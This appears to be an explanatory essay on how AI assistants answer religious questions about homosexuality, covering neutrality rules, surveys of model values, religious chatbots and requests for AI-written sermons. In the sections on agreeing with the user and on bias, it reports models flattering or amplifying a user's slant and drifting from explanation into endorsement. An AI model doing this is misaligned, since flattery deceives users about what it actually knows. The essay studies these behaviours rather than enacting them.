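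The rule works well for the question "What does the Catholic Church teach?" It also protects affirming believers if the assistant applies it evenly. When a user asks how The Reformation Project reads Romans 1, the assistant should give that group's argument about exploitation in terms its members would recognize, without adding a traditional reply the user didn't ask for.

This approach works less well where adherents have no consensus. The founder of hyder.ai, a chatbot for Shia Muslims, told Brown that it identifies which scholar holds a position instead of presenting one opinion as binding on everyone. ZeMKI's *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026) lets researchers compare how models speak for different believers. It contains 960 answers to a religious question from four models, each speaking as one of six Christian or six Muslim personas. But the people who build such tools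 still decide which voices count as Shia or Christian.

Many users ask questions such as "What does the Bible say about homosexuality?" without naming a tradition, and Catholics, Baptists and affirming Christians all claim the Bible. Users also disagree about what they want in such cases, so no single format will satisfy a whole congregation or the wider public. Barna found that 60% of the pastors wanted AI to explain the main interpretations of a disputed passage without choosing one, but only 26% of practising Christians did. Another 26% of practising Christians wanted to know which interpretation is best, about one in five wanted only the most widely accepted one, and 19% wanted AI to stay out of it.

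The three rules work best together because they apply to different parts of a question. If the user names a tradition, its teaching should come first and take up most of the answer. The assistant should rely on scholarship for claims about words and dates. The number of people who hold a view should mainly affect how the assistant labels it, as in "most Christian churches teach" or "a minority of Muslim writers argue", not how well the assistant explains it.

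To explain the Bible's teaching without taking a side, an assistant would say which passages condemn same-sex acts, that most churches take them as a lasting prohibition, and that affirming Christians think the writers had other practices in mind. It should give each side's main reason in a sentence or two. A traditional reader may still complain that a minority view got nearly half the answer, and an affirming reader may complain that the affirming view came second. The assistant can address both complaints only by explaining why it arranged the answer that way and offering more on either reading.

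Israelsen and colleagues' method of reversing the question would show whether an assistant keeps to this in practice. A tester could ask it to explain the traditional reading of Romans 1 and, in a separate conversation, the affirming one. If the assistant regularly adds a caveat or rebuttal to only one of them, it is taking a side, even if each answer sounds neutral on its own.

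## Should an assistant agree that homosexuality is a sin?

Whether an assistant should endorse the traditional teaching depends partly on how the user words the request, because three questions that sound alike need different answers.

A user who asks "Is homosexuality a sin in Islam?" is asking for an explanation. The assistant can answer, without committing itself to Islam, that mainstream Sunni scholars consider same-sex acts sinful and that a minority of Muslim writers disagree.

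"Is homosexuality a sin?" is a theological question. A sin is an offence against God, so "yes" implies that God exists and forbids the act, and that the assistant can know this. "No" is also a theological claim if it means that God doesn't mind, but an atheist might say "no" because he thinks nothing is a sin. The user couldn't tell which the assistant meant. It is better for the assistant to explain that the answer depends on whose account of God's law the user accepts, briefly give the main positions and ask whether the user has a tradition in mind.

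Whether homosexuality is wrong is a moral question, and people can argue about it without mentioning God. Believers themselves often distinguish between what their religion forbids and what is morally wrong. An observant Jew can think that God forbids him pork without thinking that his neighbour does wrong by eating it. So the assistant can't settle the moral question by reporting what a religion forbids, and it may have to discuss consent, harm and the purpose of sex.

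### Declining to take a stance

OpenAI tells its models to withhold a verdict by default, and Anthropic allows Claude to do so. The best argument for this is that hundreds of millions of people use language models every day, and a company that trained its assistant to call gay sex sinful, or blameless, would be pressing one answer on all of them. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That passage is about obedience, but the same worry applies to opinions. One early Anthropic statement similarly described Claude's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs".

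Some religious critics don't accept that withholding a verdict is neutral. Brad Hill of Gloo, an American company that builds AI tools for churches, argues in Christianity Today's *Should We Bring AI into the Church?* (2025) that general chatbots already carry values and that their answers on ethics may contradict scripture. Axios notes that never mentioning religion can make secularism the default. This complaint is strong against an assistant that omits Christian teaching, but weaker against one that explains it in full and declines to rule on it. A Christian who regards scripture as God's word may still object to seeing it presented as one opinion among several.

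The gay user's objection is harder to answer. Telling someone that "people disagree about whether your marriage is wrong" treats the morality of the most important relationship in their life as an open question. Some American churches once taught that God forbade interracial marriage, and few people today would want an assistant to present both sides of that question.

A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* thinks that "both sides" answers aren't good enough when the stakes are high, and proposes that models separate factual claims from value judgments. This would improve many answers to "Is it wrong?" If a user thinks homosexuality is wrong because it is an illness, the assistant can say that it isn't an illness without taking a moral position. The Southern Baptists' 2003 resolution calls a homosexual lifestyle "dangerous" to individuals and society, which is also partly a factual claim.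 Once the assistant has dealt with the facts, the remaining arguments mostly appeal to God's command or to the natural purpose of sex. The assistant can be neutral about those without pretending that every argument on each side is equally good.

### Rejecting the condemnation

Others think the assistant should affirm the equal worth of gay people and say plainly that their relationships are not wrong. Their best argument is that this is a matter of basic rights, on which developers ask for clear answers. OpenAI has promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and tells the models to call fundamental violations of human rights wrong. Parents who throw out a gay son, and governments that imprison gay men, often justify it by saying that homosexuality is sinful. On this view, an assistant can't consistently condemn such treatment and stay neutral about the belief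 used to justify it.

The main objection is that equal worth and the absence of sin are separate claims. The Catechism teaches that gay people have equal worth and that homosexual acts are sinful. The assistant would need a theological argument to tell a Catholic that the Church is wrong about sin, and an appeal to human rights isn't one. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's criminal ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, but churches there remained free to teach that such sex was a sin. Even The Reformation Project, which rejects the traditional teaching, bases its case on what Paul meant.

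In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with irreconcilable religious beliefs can still agree on principles of justice that treat everyone as free and equal, as long as those principles don't depend on any one religion. Applied to an assistant, this suggests that it should be firm about gay people's equal standing and leave the question of sin to the churches. But Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic laws, not a private company's chatbot. Separating equal standing from sin also resembles the churches' own distinction between the person and the act, which many gay people reject. They could hear the same distinction in an assistant that says "you have equal worth, and believers disagree about your relationship."

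Much of the dispute is about what makes a moral question contested. If widespread disagreement is enough to make it contested, the right answer changes from place to place. An assistant that followed local opinion would reassure a gay man in Amsterdam and condemn one in Amman, who probably needs the reassurance more. Anthropic's test is whether informed people disagree because of their values or ambiguous evidence. That depends less on location, but Anthropic still has to decide who counts as informed.

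Tolerance of homosexuality could be a local value that Western companies export, as a critic might argue, and still be right. Nor would a violation of rights become acceptable because it was popular elsewhere. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) treats popularity and rights as separate questions. It compares models' survey answers with those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries, and also measures the models against human rights standards, including dignity and equality.

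An assistant should say without hedging that gay people have the same worth as anyone else, and that nobody should assault or imprison them for being gay. These are matters of rights, so it doesn't need to add that theologians differ. Rights don't settle whether God forbids what two men do in private, so the case for neutrality is strongest there. The question "Is it wrong?" falls between these two cases. The assistant can fairly point out that most of the surviving arguments against gay relationships depend on religious or natural-law premises, and a user who doesn't share those premises can then draw the obvious conclusion.

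### What surveys of models have found

A model's training may make it lean one way regardless of the rules. Researchers have looked for such leanings using the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries rate homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten of the survey's questions, including this one, to five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They plotted the answers on a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from "survival" values to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of different sexual orientations. All five models leaned towards self-expression. Their answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from those of African and Islamic ones.

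Those models are now old. The map also combines ten questions, so a model's position on it doesn't measure its view of homosexuality alone. The newer studies don't isolate that view either. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, gave survey questions to four fairly small or older models and found them more progressive than the world average on abortion. They also asked about homosexuality but don't discuss those answers separately.

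The most recent study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how a population would divide among the possible answers. When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 0.15 and 0.24. For scale, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

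Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units. Their estimates also tended to be out of date. Claude's estimates for a country best matched a survey about seven years older than the latest one, and Gemini's matched one about four and a half years older. These errors matter when a user asks what people in Thailand or Iran think of homosexuality today. Daryani and colleagues asked the models to predict other people's views, so the results don't show which answer Claude or Gemini would give as its own.

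In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) show how much the wording of a prompt matters. They put 101 survey questions, including the one on homosexuality, to four models in seven languages. In some versions the user says, for example, "I am from Egypt". Others tell the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or ask how someone from Egypt would answer. The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers moved towards the real survey answers, compared with asking in English and naming no country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative figure means the models' answers moved further from the survey answers.

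| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For every model except Claude, asking for a prediction worked best. This supports treating "What would a Jordanian Muslim say?" as a request for explanation, since the same models did worse when they had to speak as the believer. All four models improved most on questions about religiosity, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't report results for homosexuality separately. They also varied the country but never the religion, so we can't tell from their results how an assistant would answer a Catholic and a Muslim from the same city.

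The prompt's language alone changed the models' answers but did not reliably bring them closer to those of the people who speak it. By contrast, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) concludes that the language of a prompt can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions. If this is right, a user who asks about homosexuality in Arabic could get a more conservative answer than one who asks in English, without having told the assistant anything about their beliefs.

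### Why a survey answer may not predict a conversation

These surveys force models to choose an answer. Zhang and colleagues told the models to give no explanation and cut off each answer after three tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model could give a number but could not say "it depends on your religion". *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeats Tao and colleagues' experiment with other models, also allows only a response value.

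Some surveys leave refusals out of their results. Daryani and colleagues discarded them and asked again. Wedgwood and colleagues excluded answers in which a model hedged or refused, which was one reason they lost about a fifth of Gemini's answers under some prompts, many of them in Arabic. Surveys like these measure how a model leans when it cannot decline, although declining to rate homosexuality may be what its developer wants.

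*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that models often express different values in questionnaires than in open conversation. It says this undermines the assumption that a questionnaire measures a stable disposition. An assistant might choose 9 out of 10 on the survey and then, in a normal chat, decline to say whether gay sex is wrong.

The survey answer could still matter if the same leaning affects the assistant's explanations. *FINEST* (2026), a study of how to improve models' answers on sensitive topics, includes an example from an older model. Asked whether people in Korea view homosexuality negatively, the model mentions religious disapproval and then adds that "there is no reason to condemn it in itself". It also lists the legalization of same-sex marriage as a sign of progress, though South Korea had not legalized it. The user had asked about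 public opinion, so this is a clear case of a model moving from explanation into endorsement, but one example can't show how often this happens.

### Agreeing with the user

An assistant could instead adopt whatever the user believes. The best argument for this is that no company has the authority to correct a person's religion. A Baptist who wants help living by his faith may not want to defend it to a chatbot first, and a gay Episcopalian may not want to either. If the assistant can't be neutral, the user's view seems a fairer starting point than the developer's.

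Dennis Petri, a scholar of religious freedom, makes a religious case against chatbots built to agree with their users in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*. He declined an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, though he shares some of its intended views. "If I want something that agrees with me, I already own a mirror", he writes. Petri wants tools that help him discover when he is wrong, which he regards as part of Christian discipleship.

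Agreeing with whatever a user believes also gives the user no information, and it can do harm when the belief is about himself. If a gay teenager writes "God hates me for this, doesn't he?", it would be cruel for an assistant to agree. The Catechism and "Navigating Differences" would both offer him a kinder answer.

Developers call this kind of agreement sycophancy and try to prevent it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes an earlier edition of OpenAI's rules. It lists the ban on sycophancy at the same level of authority as the rule on objectivity, so a user can still explicitly ask for a one-sided answer.

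There is little direct evidence on religion. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, all four models changed their answers more when the user mentioned a country than when only the language changed, even though a user who says "I am from Jordan" isn't asking for a Jordanian answer. This suggests that the models adjusted somewhat to the views they predicted the user would hold. But the adjustment was often inaccurate, as the small figures in the table show, and nationality is a poor substitute for a declared belief. Israelsen and colleagues deliberately excluded user profiles and chat history from their tests of conversion advice, so their results can't fill this gap.

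OpenAI has measured something closer. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, its researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. They worded each topic in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then graded the models' answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
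- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing without a good reason

Two of these forms of bias apply to a request for endorsement. "Yes, it's a sin" could count as a personal opinion, and "You're right, those churches are full of bigots" would amplify the user's slant. OpenAI found that both forms were among the three most common, along with one-sided coverage, and that refusals were rare. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. If the pattern extends to religion, a user who angrily denounces the churches is more likely to get agreement than one who angrily defends them.

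OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the models before them. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate on divisive issues could be much higher. If one response in a thousand concerned a divisive issue, nearly a tenth of those responses could be biased and the overall rate would still be under 0.01%.

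The evaluation has other limits. An OpenAI model graded the answers, the questions were in American English, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The topics came from party platforms and cultural issues such as gender roles, and none of the published examples is about homosexuality or scripture. A better test for this subject would give an assistant the same question from two users, one who says he believes gay sex is a sin and one who says he doesn't. Anthropic already tests Claude similarly with paired political requests, and has published results since February 2025. A model that passed would give both users the same account of the dispute, though it might begin more gently with one who was upset.

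### Answering from within a tradition

An assistant can also answer as a member of the tradition that the user or operator has chosen. A good argument for this is that "sin" has a clearer meaning inside a religion than outside one. Catholics have a Catechism and bishops to interpret it, so "Is it a sin?" has an answer when a Catholic asks a Catholic assistant. A reply that surveyed Islam and Judaism would be unhelpful.

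Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs Longbeard, the company behind the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, also raises the issue of who controls an assistant. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say", he says in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026). A church that relies on a general assistant depends on its developer for how the assistant presents doctrine. Sanders wants the Vatican to develop a benchmark for how faithful different models are to Church teaching. He has a commercial interest in the idea, but such a benchmark could also help gay Catholics if it marked down answers that left out the Catechism's demand for respect.

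Petri replies that a worldview anyone can install with an instruction "is a costume". The same model could be told to defend either the Catechism or the affirming reading, so its agreement adds no authority to either. This is a serious objection to trusting the assistant as a witness to the faith, but not to using it to look up what a church teaches. Whether someone else is responsible for what the assistant says in a role is a separate question.

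An operator's choice of tradition may also be less obvious to users than a choice they made themselves. A person who types "answer as a Southern Baptist would" knows why the answer sounds Baptist, but someone who downloads an app called a Bible assistant may not know which tradition's teaching it gives.

### Whose view does a religious chatbot give?

Many religious chatbots are run by operators that have already chosen a tradition. Gloo (2025) announced in January that it was buying Faith Assistant, whose chatbots train on a ministry's content and serve churches, seminaries and publishers. Steele Billings, Gloo's chief AI officer, told Christianity Today that when a church signs up, the software collects the statement of faith from the church's website and answers accordingly. Most of its customers are Protestant, but Billings said a Muslim organization could also use it.

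If that statement condemns homosexual acts, the church's bot can reasonably repeat the condemnation as the church's own belief. A visitor deciding whether to attend is better off knowing. The bot shouldn't present the belief as a medical fact or insult the visitor, and the developers' rules don't let an operator authorize insults. "Our church teaches that sex belongs only in marriage between a man and a woman" answers a gay visitor honestly and, unlike "Yes, it's a sin," makes clear that the judgment is the church's.

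Gloo is less clear about this with its own chatbot. It advertises that every response reflects "biblical truth" and that answers are personal to each user, and it says elsewhere that the chatbot navigates differences between denominations. These promises conflict when a Southern Baptist and an affirming Episcopalian both ask whether God blesses same-sex marriage. If each gets their own denomination's answer, at least one of them has received something other than biblical truth under that label. Gloo says it designs the chatbot to cite its sources, which helps, but users can't tell from a citation why the software used an evangelical author instead of an affirming one.

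Apps that speak as a sacred figure make it even harder to tell whether an answer is an endorsement. *DISAPOINTING*, a post on a conservative Christian blog, reports an answer from Text With Jesus, an app that imitates Christ. Asked whether gay marriage was acceptable, the app replied that people should celebrate marriage between consenting adults who love each other, calling this "the essence of my teachings". On the same page, another chatbot, Gab AI, answers that marriage is exclusively heterosexual and blames a "broader agenda" for attempts to change it. Both answers are undated anecdotes, with no sign that anyone repeated the question, and either product may answer differently now.

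Even so, the Text With Jesus answer has a problem that the opposite answer would share. Jesus doesn't discuss same-sex marriage in the Gospels. The blogger cites Jesus's words about male and female in Matthew 19, and affirming Christians cite his command to love, but both are inferring his view. An app that has Jesus state either conclusion presents a disputed reading as his own words. Researchers told Scientific American that people who mistake a chatbot's inventions for the words of the Qur'an or New Testament could be "severely misled".

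Many users seem ready to trust what an assistant tells them. In a survey of 1,514 American adults that the blog cites, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did about 40% of millennials and Generation Z. A writer in The Blaze complains that a pastor who misrepresented Christianity would be corrected by Sunday, whereas nobody corrects the chatbot. This is overstated, because developers do revise their models. But the person who got the wrong answer may never hear about the revision.

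A church's name probably increases this trust. Christianity Today's interviewer told Hill that churches send a confusing message when they warn people about chatbots and then put one on their own website. "That's my church, so why would I doubt it?" she asked. Hill agreed that this puts a heavier burden on the church, which should try to break the tool before releasing it and make sure it answers as the pastor would.

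Operators can't rely on the model's maker to tell users whose doctrine a chatbot follows. OpenAI promises people transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but only for its own products, such as ChatGPT. A church that builds on an OpenAI model therefore has to tell its visitors itself, which it could do with one line above the chat window naming the church and linking to its statement of faith.

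Gloo's church bots also have a feature that hands sensitive conversations to a person. This seems wise for most questions about faith, and Hill says the purpose is to support human relationships. But the feature carries a particular risk for a gay teenager in a conservative congregation, who may have asked the bot because he couldn't ask anyone at church. If he types "Is it a sin if I like boys?" and the bot connects him to the youth pastor, it may reveal something he has told nobody. The bot should tell him who will read the message and let him say no before it passes anything on.

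## Should an assistant write a new sermon condemning homosexuality?

When an assistant quotes Romans 1:26–27, every word comes from a published translation. A twenty-minute sermon on those verses takes about 2,500 words, and the assistant would have to write nearly all of them.

An assistant that writes a sermon on Romans 1 also has to decide how much of it to devote to same-sex acts. Only two of the chapter's 32 verses, 26 and 27, concern them. In the rest, Paul writes about his hope of visiting Rome, his confidence in the gospel, people who worship images, and a long list of other wrongs that includes envy, gossip and disobedience to parents.

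A sermon applies the text to people alive today, such as a listener's nephew who is marrying his boyfriend in June. It is also meant to persuade listeners, with stories and a closing appeal, whereas a bare quotation leaves readers to decide how much force the text has. And an assistant can write any number of sermons. The Lutheran pastor Naomi Sease Carriker says in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* that ChatGPT gave her 900 words in less than thirty seconds. She thought the sermon was really good, but using it felt wrong, and she decided not to preach it.

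### How many preachers use AI?

Surveys of American clergy give very different results on AI use, partly because their questions differ. Barna, a polling company, surveyed 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025 for *New Research*, and 24% said they write or edit sermons with AI. Half use it for brainstorming and 36% for biblical or theological research. Barna says sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since 2024, but its figures can't show how fast the practice has grown, because the earlier one, 12%, was the share of pastors who felt comfortable using AI to write sermons.

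Lifeway Research found much less overall AI use than Barna did. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that 10% of Protestant pastors told Lifeway they used AI regularly and 32% that they were experimenting with it, while 38% avoid or ignore it. In Barna's survey, only 13% of pastors said they don't use it at all. Barna reports use task by task, so it may have counted pastors who once made a flyer with AI and don't think of themselves as users. Barna also produced its figures with Gloo, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

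ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 64% of preaching leaders having used AI in sermon preparation, the same share as in 2025. The organizers promote AI to churches, and their 509 respondents were probably more enthusiastic about it than most clergy. Sermon preparation can also include minor tasks, such as looking up a Greek word. ChatGPT was the most common tool, at 84%, followed by Gemini at 38% and Claude at 21%. Only 9% of the churches had a formal AI policy, so most pastors probably decide for themselves what to ask it for.

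Of these figures, Barna's 24% comes closest to measuring how many pastors use AI to compose sermons, but it includes pastors who only had AI correct their own text. None of the surveys shows how many of the sermons were about homosexuality.

### One request, four drafts

Suppose a pastor asks for a twenty-minute sermon on Romans 1 for his conservative congregation and doesn't mention homosexuality. An assistant that spends the whole sermon on verses 26 and 27 because he said "conservative" is stereotyping him. It would do better to ask how much he wants to say about those verses. If he says he wants to preach the traditional teaching plainly, the assistant could write several very different sermons.

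The mildest draft calls same-sex acts sinful. It follows Paul's argument that people who stopped honouring God fell into wrong desires, and it names these acts among the results, along with envy and gossip. Verse 32 needs care because Paul says that people who do such things "deserve to die". The draft applies this judgement to everyone in Paul's list, including disobedient children, and then turns to the start of chapter 2, where Paul rebukes whoever judges others. The assistant should write this sermon if the pastor wants it, because it condemns conduct on religious grounds and places the congregation under the same judgement.

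In a second draft, the pastor preaches the same teaching but also speaks to the gay people in the room, whom the first draft discussed as if they were absent. He tells them they are welcome, warns the others against jokes, and tells parents not to throw a gay child out of the house. Both drafts are acceptable, but the second is better, and an assistant could reasonably offer it first because the pastor can cut whatever he doesn't want. The assistant should not include a promise that prayer or counselling will make a gay listener straight. That is a psychological claim that major medical organizations reject, and a teenager might act on it.

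The assistant should refuse to write a third draft, which calls gay people diseased or dangerous. Unlike the first two drafts, which condemned acts, this one condemns people, and it relies on false factual claims. A pastor can say that he knows from scripture what God forbids, but Romans doesn't say that gay people are mentally ill or a threat to children.

Some sermons reach the same point using only biblical words. Paul says the people he describes are full of murder, envy and malice. A preacher who applies that description to the gay couple across the road accuses them of things they haven't done, and the assistant shouldn't write that for him either. The Southern Baptists' 2003 phrase about a "dangerous" lifestyle is harder to judge, because it might refer to spiritual danger. The assistant could ask the preacher which kind of danger he means.

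In the last draft, the preacher tells his congregation that men who have sex with men should be put to death today, as Leviticus 20:13 prescribes. A preacher may say that the law of ancient Israel prescribed death, and may even defend God's justice in prescribing it, without asking anyone to act. The assistant should refuse to write this draft because it calls for violence, however calm the language and whether the preacher wants the state or the congregation to carry it out. It can offer to write one of the first two drafts instead.

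### If the pastor has already written it

Proofreading and translating raise different problems, because the condemnation is already in the user's text. The table gives a suggested answer for each sermon.

| The user's sermon | Correct the spelling | Translate it for preaching | Translate it for someone who wants to know what it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the acts sinful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
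| Adds pastoral care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calls gay people diseased or dangerous | Yes, but point out the false claims | No | Yes |
| Urges the death penalty | No | No | Yes |

The third row is the most debatable. OpenAI's leniency towards text that users supply would probably cover correcting the spelling. If the sermon makes a false claim about disease, the assistant should query it, as a human copy editor would. Someone stricter might say that the assistant shouldn't improve such a sermon at all. That view is more persuasive if the pastor wants to publish the text, because correcting the spelling makes no difference to a congregation that only hears it.

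Translation can do more harm than proofreading because it gives the sermon to people who couldn't have understood it before. But it can also help the people the sermon attacks. A gay man may want to know what his mother's pastor said about him in Korean, and a bishop investigating a complaint needs the worst sentences translated exactly. A softened version would mislead them both. Proofreading a call for executions helps only the person who wrote it.

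An assistant often can't tell why someone wants a translation. It seems fair to assume that most people who paste in a foreign text want to understand it, although a preacher could exploit that assumption by not mentioning his plans.

### The case for writing the sermon

The arguments for writing such a sermon support only the first two drafts, because no reasonable principle of serving religious users requires an assistant to call people diseased or urge their deaths.

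The strongest argument for writing the sermon is that an assistant should serve religious groups equally. An assistant that helps a rabbi with Exodus and an affirming pastor with Romans 1, but turns away a Baptist who asks for this sermon, treats one religious group worse than the others. A Southern Baptist pastor would also have little choice about the message, because preaching the affirming reading would contradict his denomination's confession.

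Sermons like the first draft are also ordinary religious speech. Churches have preached this teaching for centuries, and millions of people hear it without thinking it extreme. A developer therefore needs a better reason than disliking the message to make a general-purpose writing tool refuse such sermons. Whether they are legal is a separate question, which courts have had to decide for both sermons and printed messages.

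Supporters add that finished sermons on Romans 1 are easy to find online, so a refusal prevents very little. This argument is weaker here than it was for quoting. Someone who needs the exact words of Leviticus can't make them up, but a pastor who is refused a sermon can write his own, which is part of his job. The easy availability of sermons also suggests that a refusal inconveniences him little.

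The last argument is that the pastor is the responsible author, because he commissions the sermon, edits it and preaches it under his own name. Preachers borrowed material long before chatbots existed. Moore (2023), in *AI Might Teach, But It Can't Preach*, recalls his pastor giving him a book of "sermon starters" when he was about twelve. In the Lifeway survey, 84% of pastors worried that AI-generated text has to be edited for errors, which suggests that many would check a draft before using it. The argument is much weaker if the pastor reads out the assistant's text unchanged. In ChurchTechToday's survey, 46% had not told their congregations about their use of AI in any form, so listeners may not know that an assistant helped write the sermon.

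Some Christians would prefer that no pastor use AI to write sermons. Moore thinks a chatbot can write but can't preach, because a congregation should hear from a fellow sinner who has struggled with the text. In the story that Michigan Public carried, the theologian Brad East says "the drudgery is part of the point". These critics would presumably object just as much to an AI-written sermon for an affirming church, so their view gives a developer no reason to refuse only sermons that condemn homosexuality.

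### The case against

A gay critic can fairly point out that Paul wrote the condemnation an assistant quotes from Romans, but a developer whose assistant writes such sermons has built a product that produces new condemnations on request. The pastor asked for the sermon, but the assistant chose the words. If even the mildest draft demeans gay people, as many of them believe, then the assistant has written demeaning text that can't be blamed on an earlier author.

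The assistant also writes without knowing who will listen. Paul Hoffman, a pastor in Rhode Island, asks about sermons in general, "Does AI know the stories of your people?" His question matters especially for a sermon on homosexuality. A pastor who knows that a boy in the youth group has stopped eating since he came out might postpone the sermon or change half of it. When he edits the draft, a good pastor can correct for what the assistant didn't know, which is a reason for the assistant to ask him who will be listening.

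A widely used model's mistakes are more serious than a human ghostwriter's because they reach more churches. A ghostwriter's cruel phrase affects a few congregations, but a model could give the same phrase to thousands, and its developer would be spreading one way of condemning gay people. A refusal would affect just as many churches, because the developer would be withholding help from one side of a religious dispute.

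The most serious objection is that sermons condemning homosexuality damage the health of gay people who hear them. This objection depends on evidence about churches, and whether an assistant makes the damage worse depends on how persuasive its writing is.

### Gay people's mental health in religious settings

Much of the research relates people's religiousness to their mental health without separating churches that condemn homosexuality from those that don't. *Religiousness, sexual orientation, and depression among emerging adults in U.S. higher education* used the Healthy Minds Study, a large survey of American students. Belonging to most major religions was associated with lower odds of depression, but the association was weaker and sometimes not statistically significant among students who weren't heterosexual. *Associations Among Religiosity, Religious Rejection, Mental Health, and Suicidal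 Ideation* cites a similar result for suicide. Among heterosexual people, those who considered religion important were less likely to think about or attempt suicide, but this wasn't true among sexual minorities. This evidence suggests that religion protects gay people less than it protects others, but not that it makes them ill.

A few studies deal more directly with condemnation. *The Relationship of Religious Comfort and Struggle with Anxiety* reviews one by Yakushko, who questioned gay, lesbian and bisexual people at a conference promoting the full acceptance of homosexuality in a Christian denomination. Those who had ever attended a conservative, punitive church had lower self-esteem and more stress about their orientation. The sample was small, and people who go to such a conference may have had worse experiences than gay members who stayed in conservative churches. The same review cites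 Lease and colleagues, who found that affirming experiences of faith were good for gay men's and lesbians' well-being.

*Religious Affiliation, Internalized Homonegativity and Depressive Symptoms* found that gay men in Brazil who were Christians or Spiritualists had more negative feelings about their own homosexuality than other gay men. But over 60% of the men had clinical-level symptoms of depression, whatever their affiliation. The results connect religion with shame more clearly than with depression.

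*Science, Scripture, and Sexuality*, a paper on the United Methodist Church's dispute over homosexuality, cites research by Meladze and Brown in which half of the gay men who followed Christianity, Islam or Judaism could not resolve the conflict between their religion and their sexuality. It also cites American health surveys in which gay, lesbian and bisexual students were about three times as likely as heterosexual students to consider suicide and more than four times as likely to attempt it. The surveys compare students by orientation, so they don't show how much religion contributes to these differences.

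None of these figures measures the effect of hearing a sermon. A correlation between conservative churches and distress could arise because sermons hurt people, because parents in those churches reject their children, or because people who are already ashamed of their sexuality look for a strict church. The gay people who suffer most may also leave, so a survey of current members would make these churches look safer than they are. Even if a study showed that sermons condemning homosexuality cause depression, it wouldn't show that the assistant causes depression by writing one. A pastor whose request is refused will probably preach on Romans 1 anyway, so the assistant is responsible at most for the difference between his sermon and the one it would have written, which might well be kinder.

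Still, waiting for proof before taking the risk seriously would be unreasonable. Being told for years that any relationship you could have is sinful plausibly does harm, and the studies are consistent with that. They are reason enough to write such a sermon with care for gay listeners, but too indirect to justify refusing every request for one.

### Would AI make the sermon more persuasive?

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the position again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It beat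 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Among those who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

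Preaching differs from these tasks in ways that probably reduce the AI's advantage, which seems to have come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters typed 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. A preacher has all week to prepare and can speak for twenty minutes without interruption, so he can already include as many arguments as he likes.

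A conservative congregation also mostly agrees with the teaching before the sermon starts. In the experiments, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who initially had low agreement and 3.7 among those with high agreement. The participants didn't know their persuaders, whereas a congregation usually knows its pastor and may trust him more than any text. That trust could make a sermon more persuasive than a chat, whoever wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and many people hear a sermon every week.

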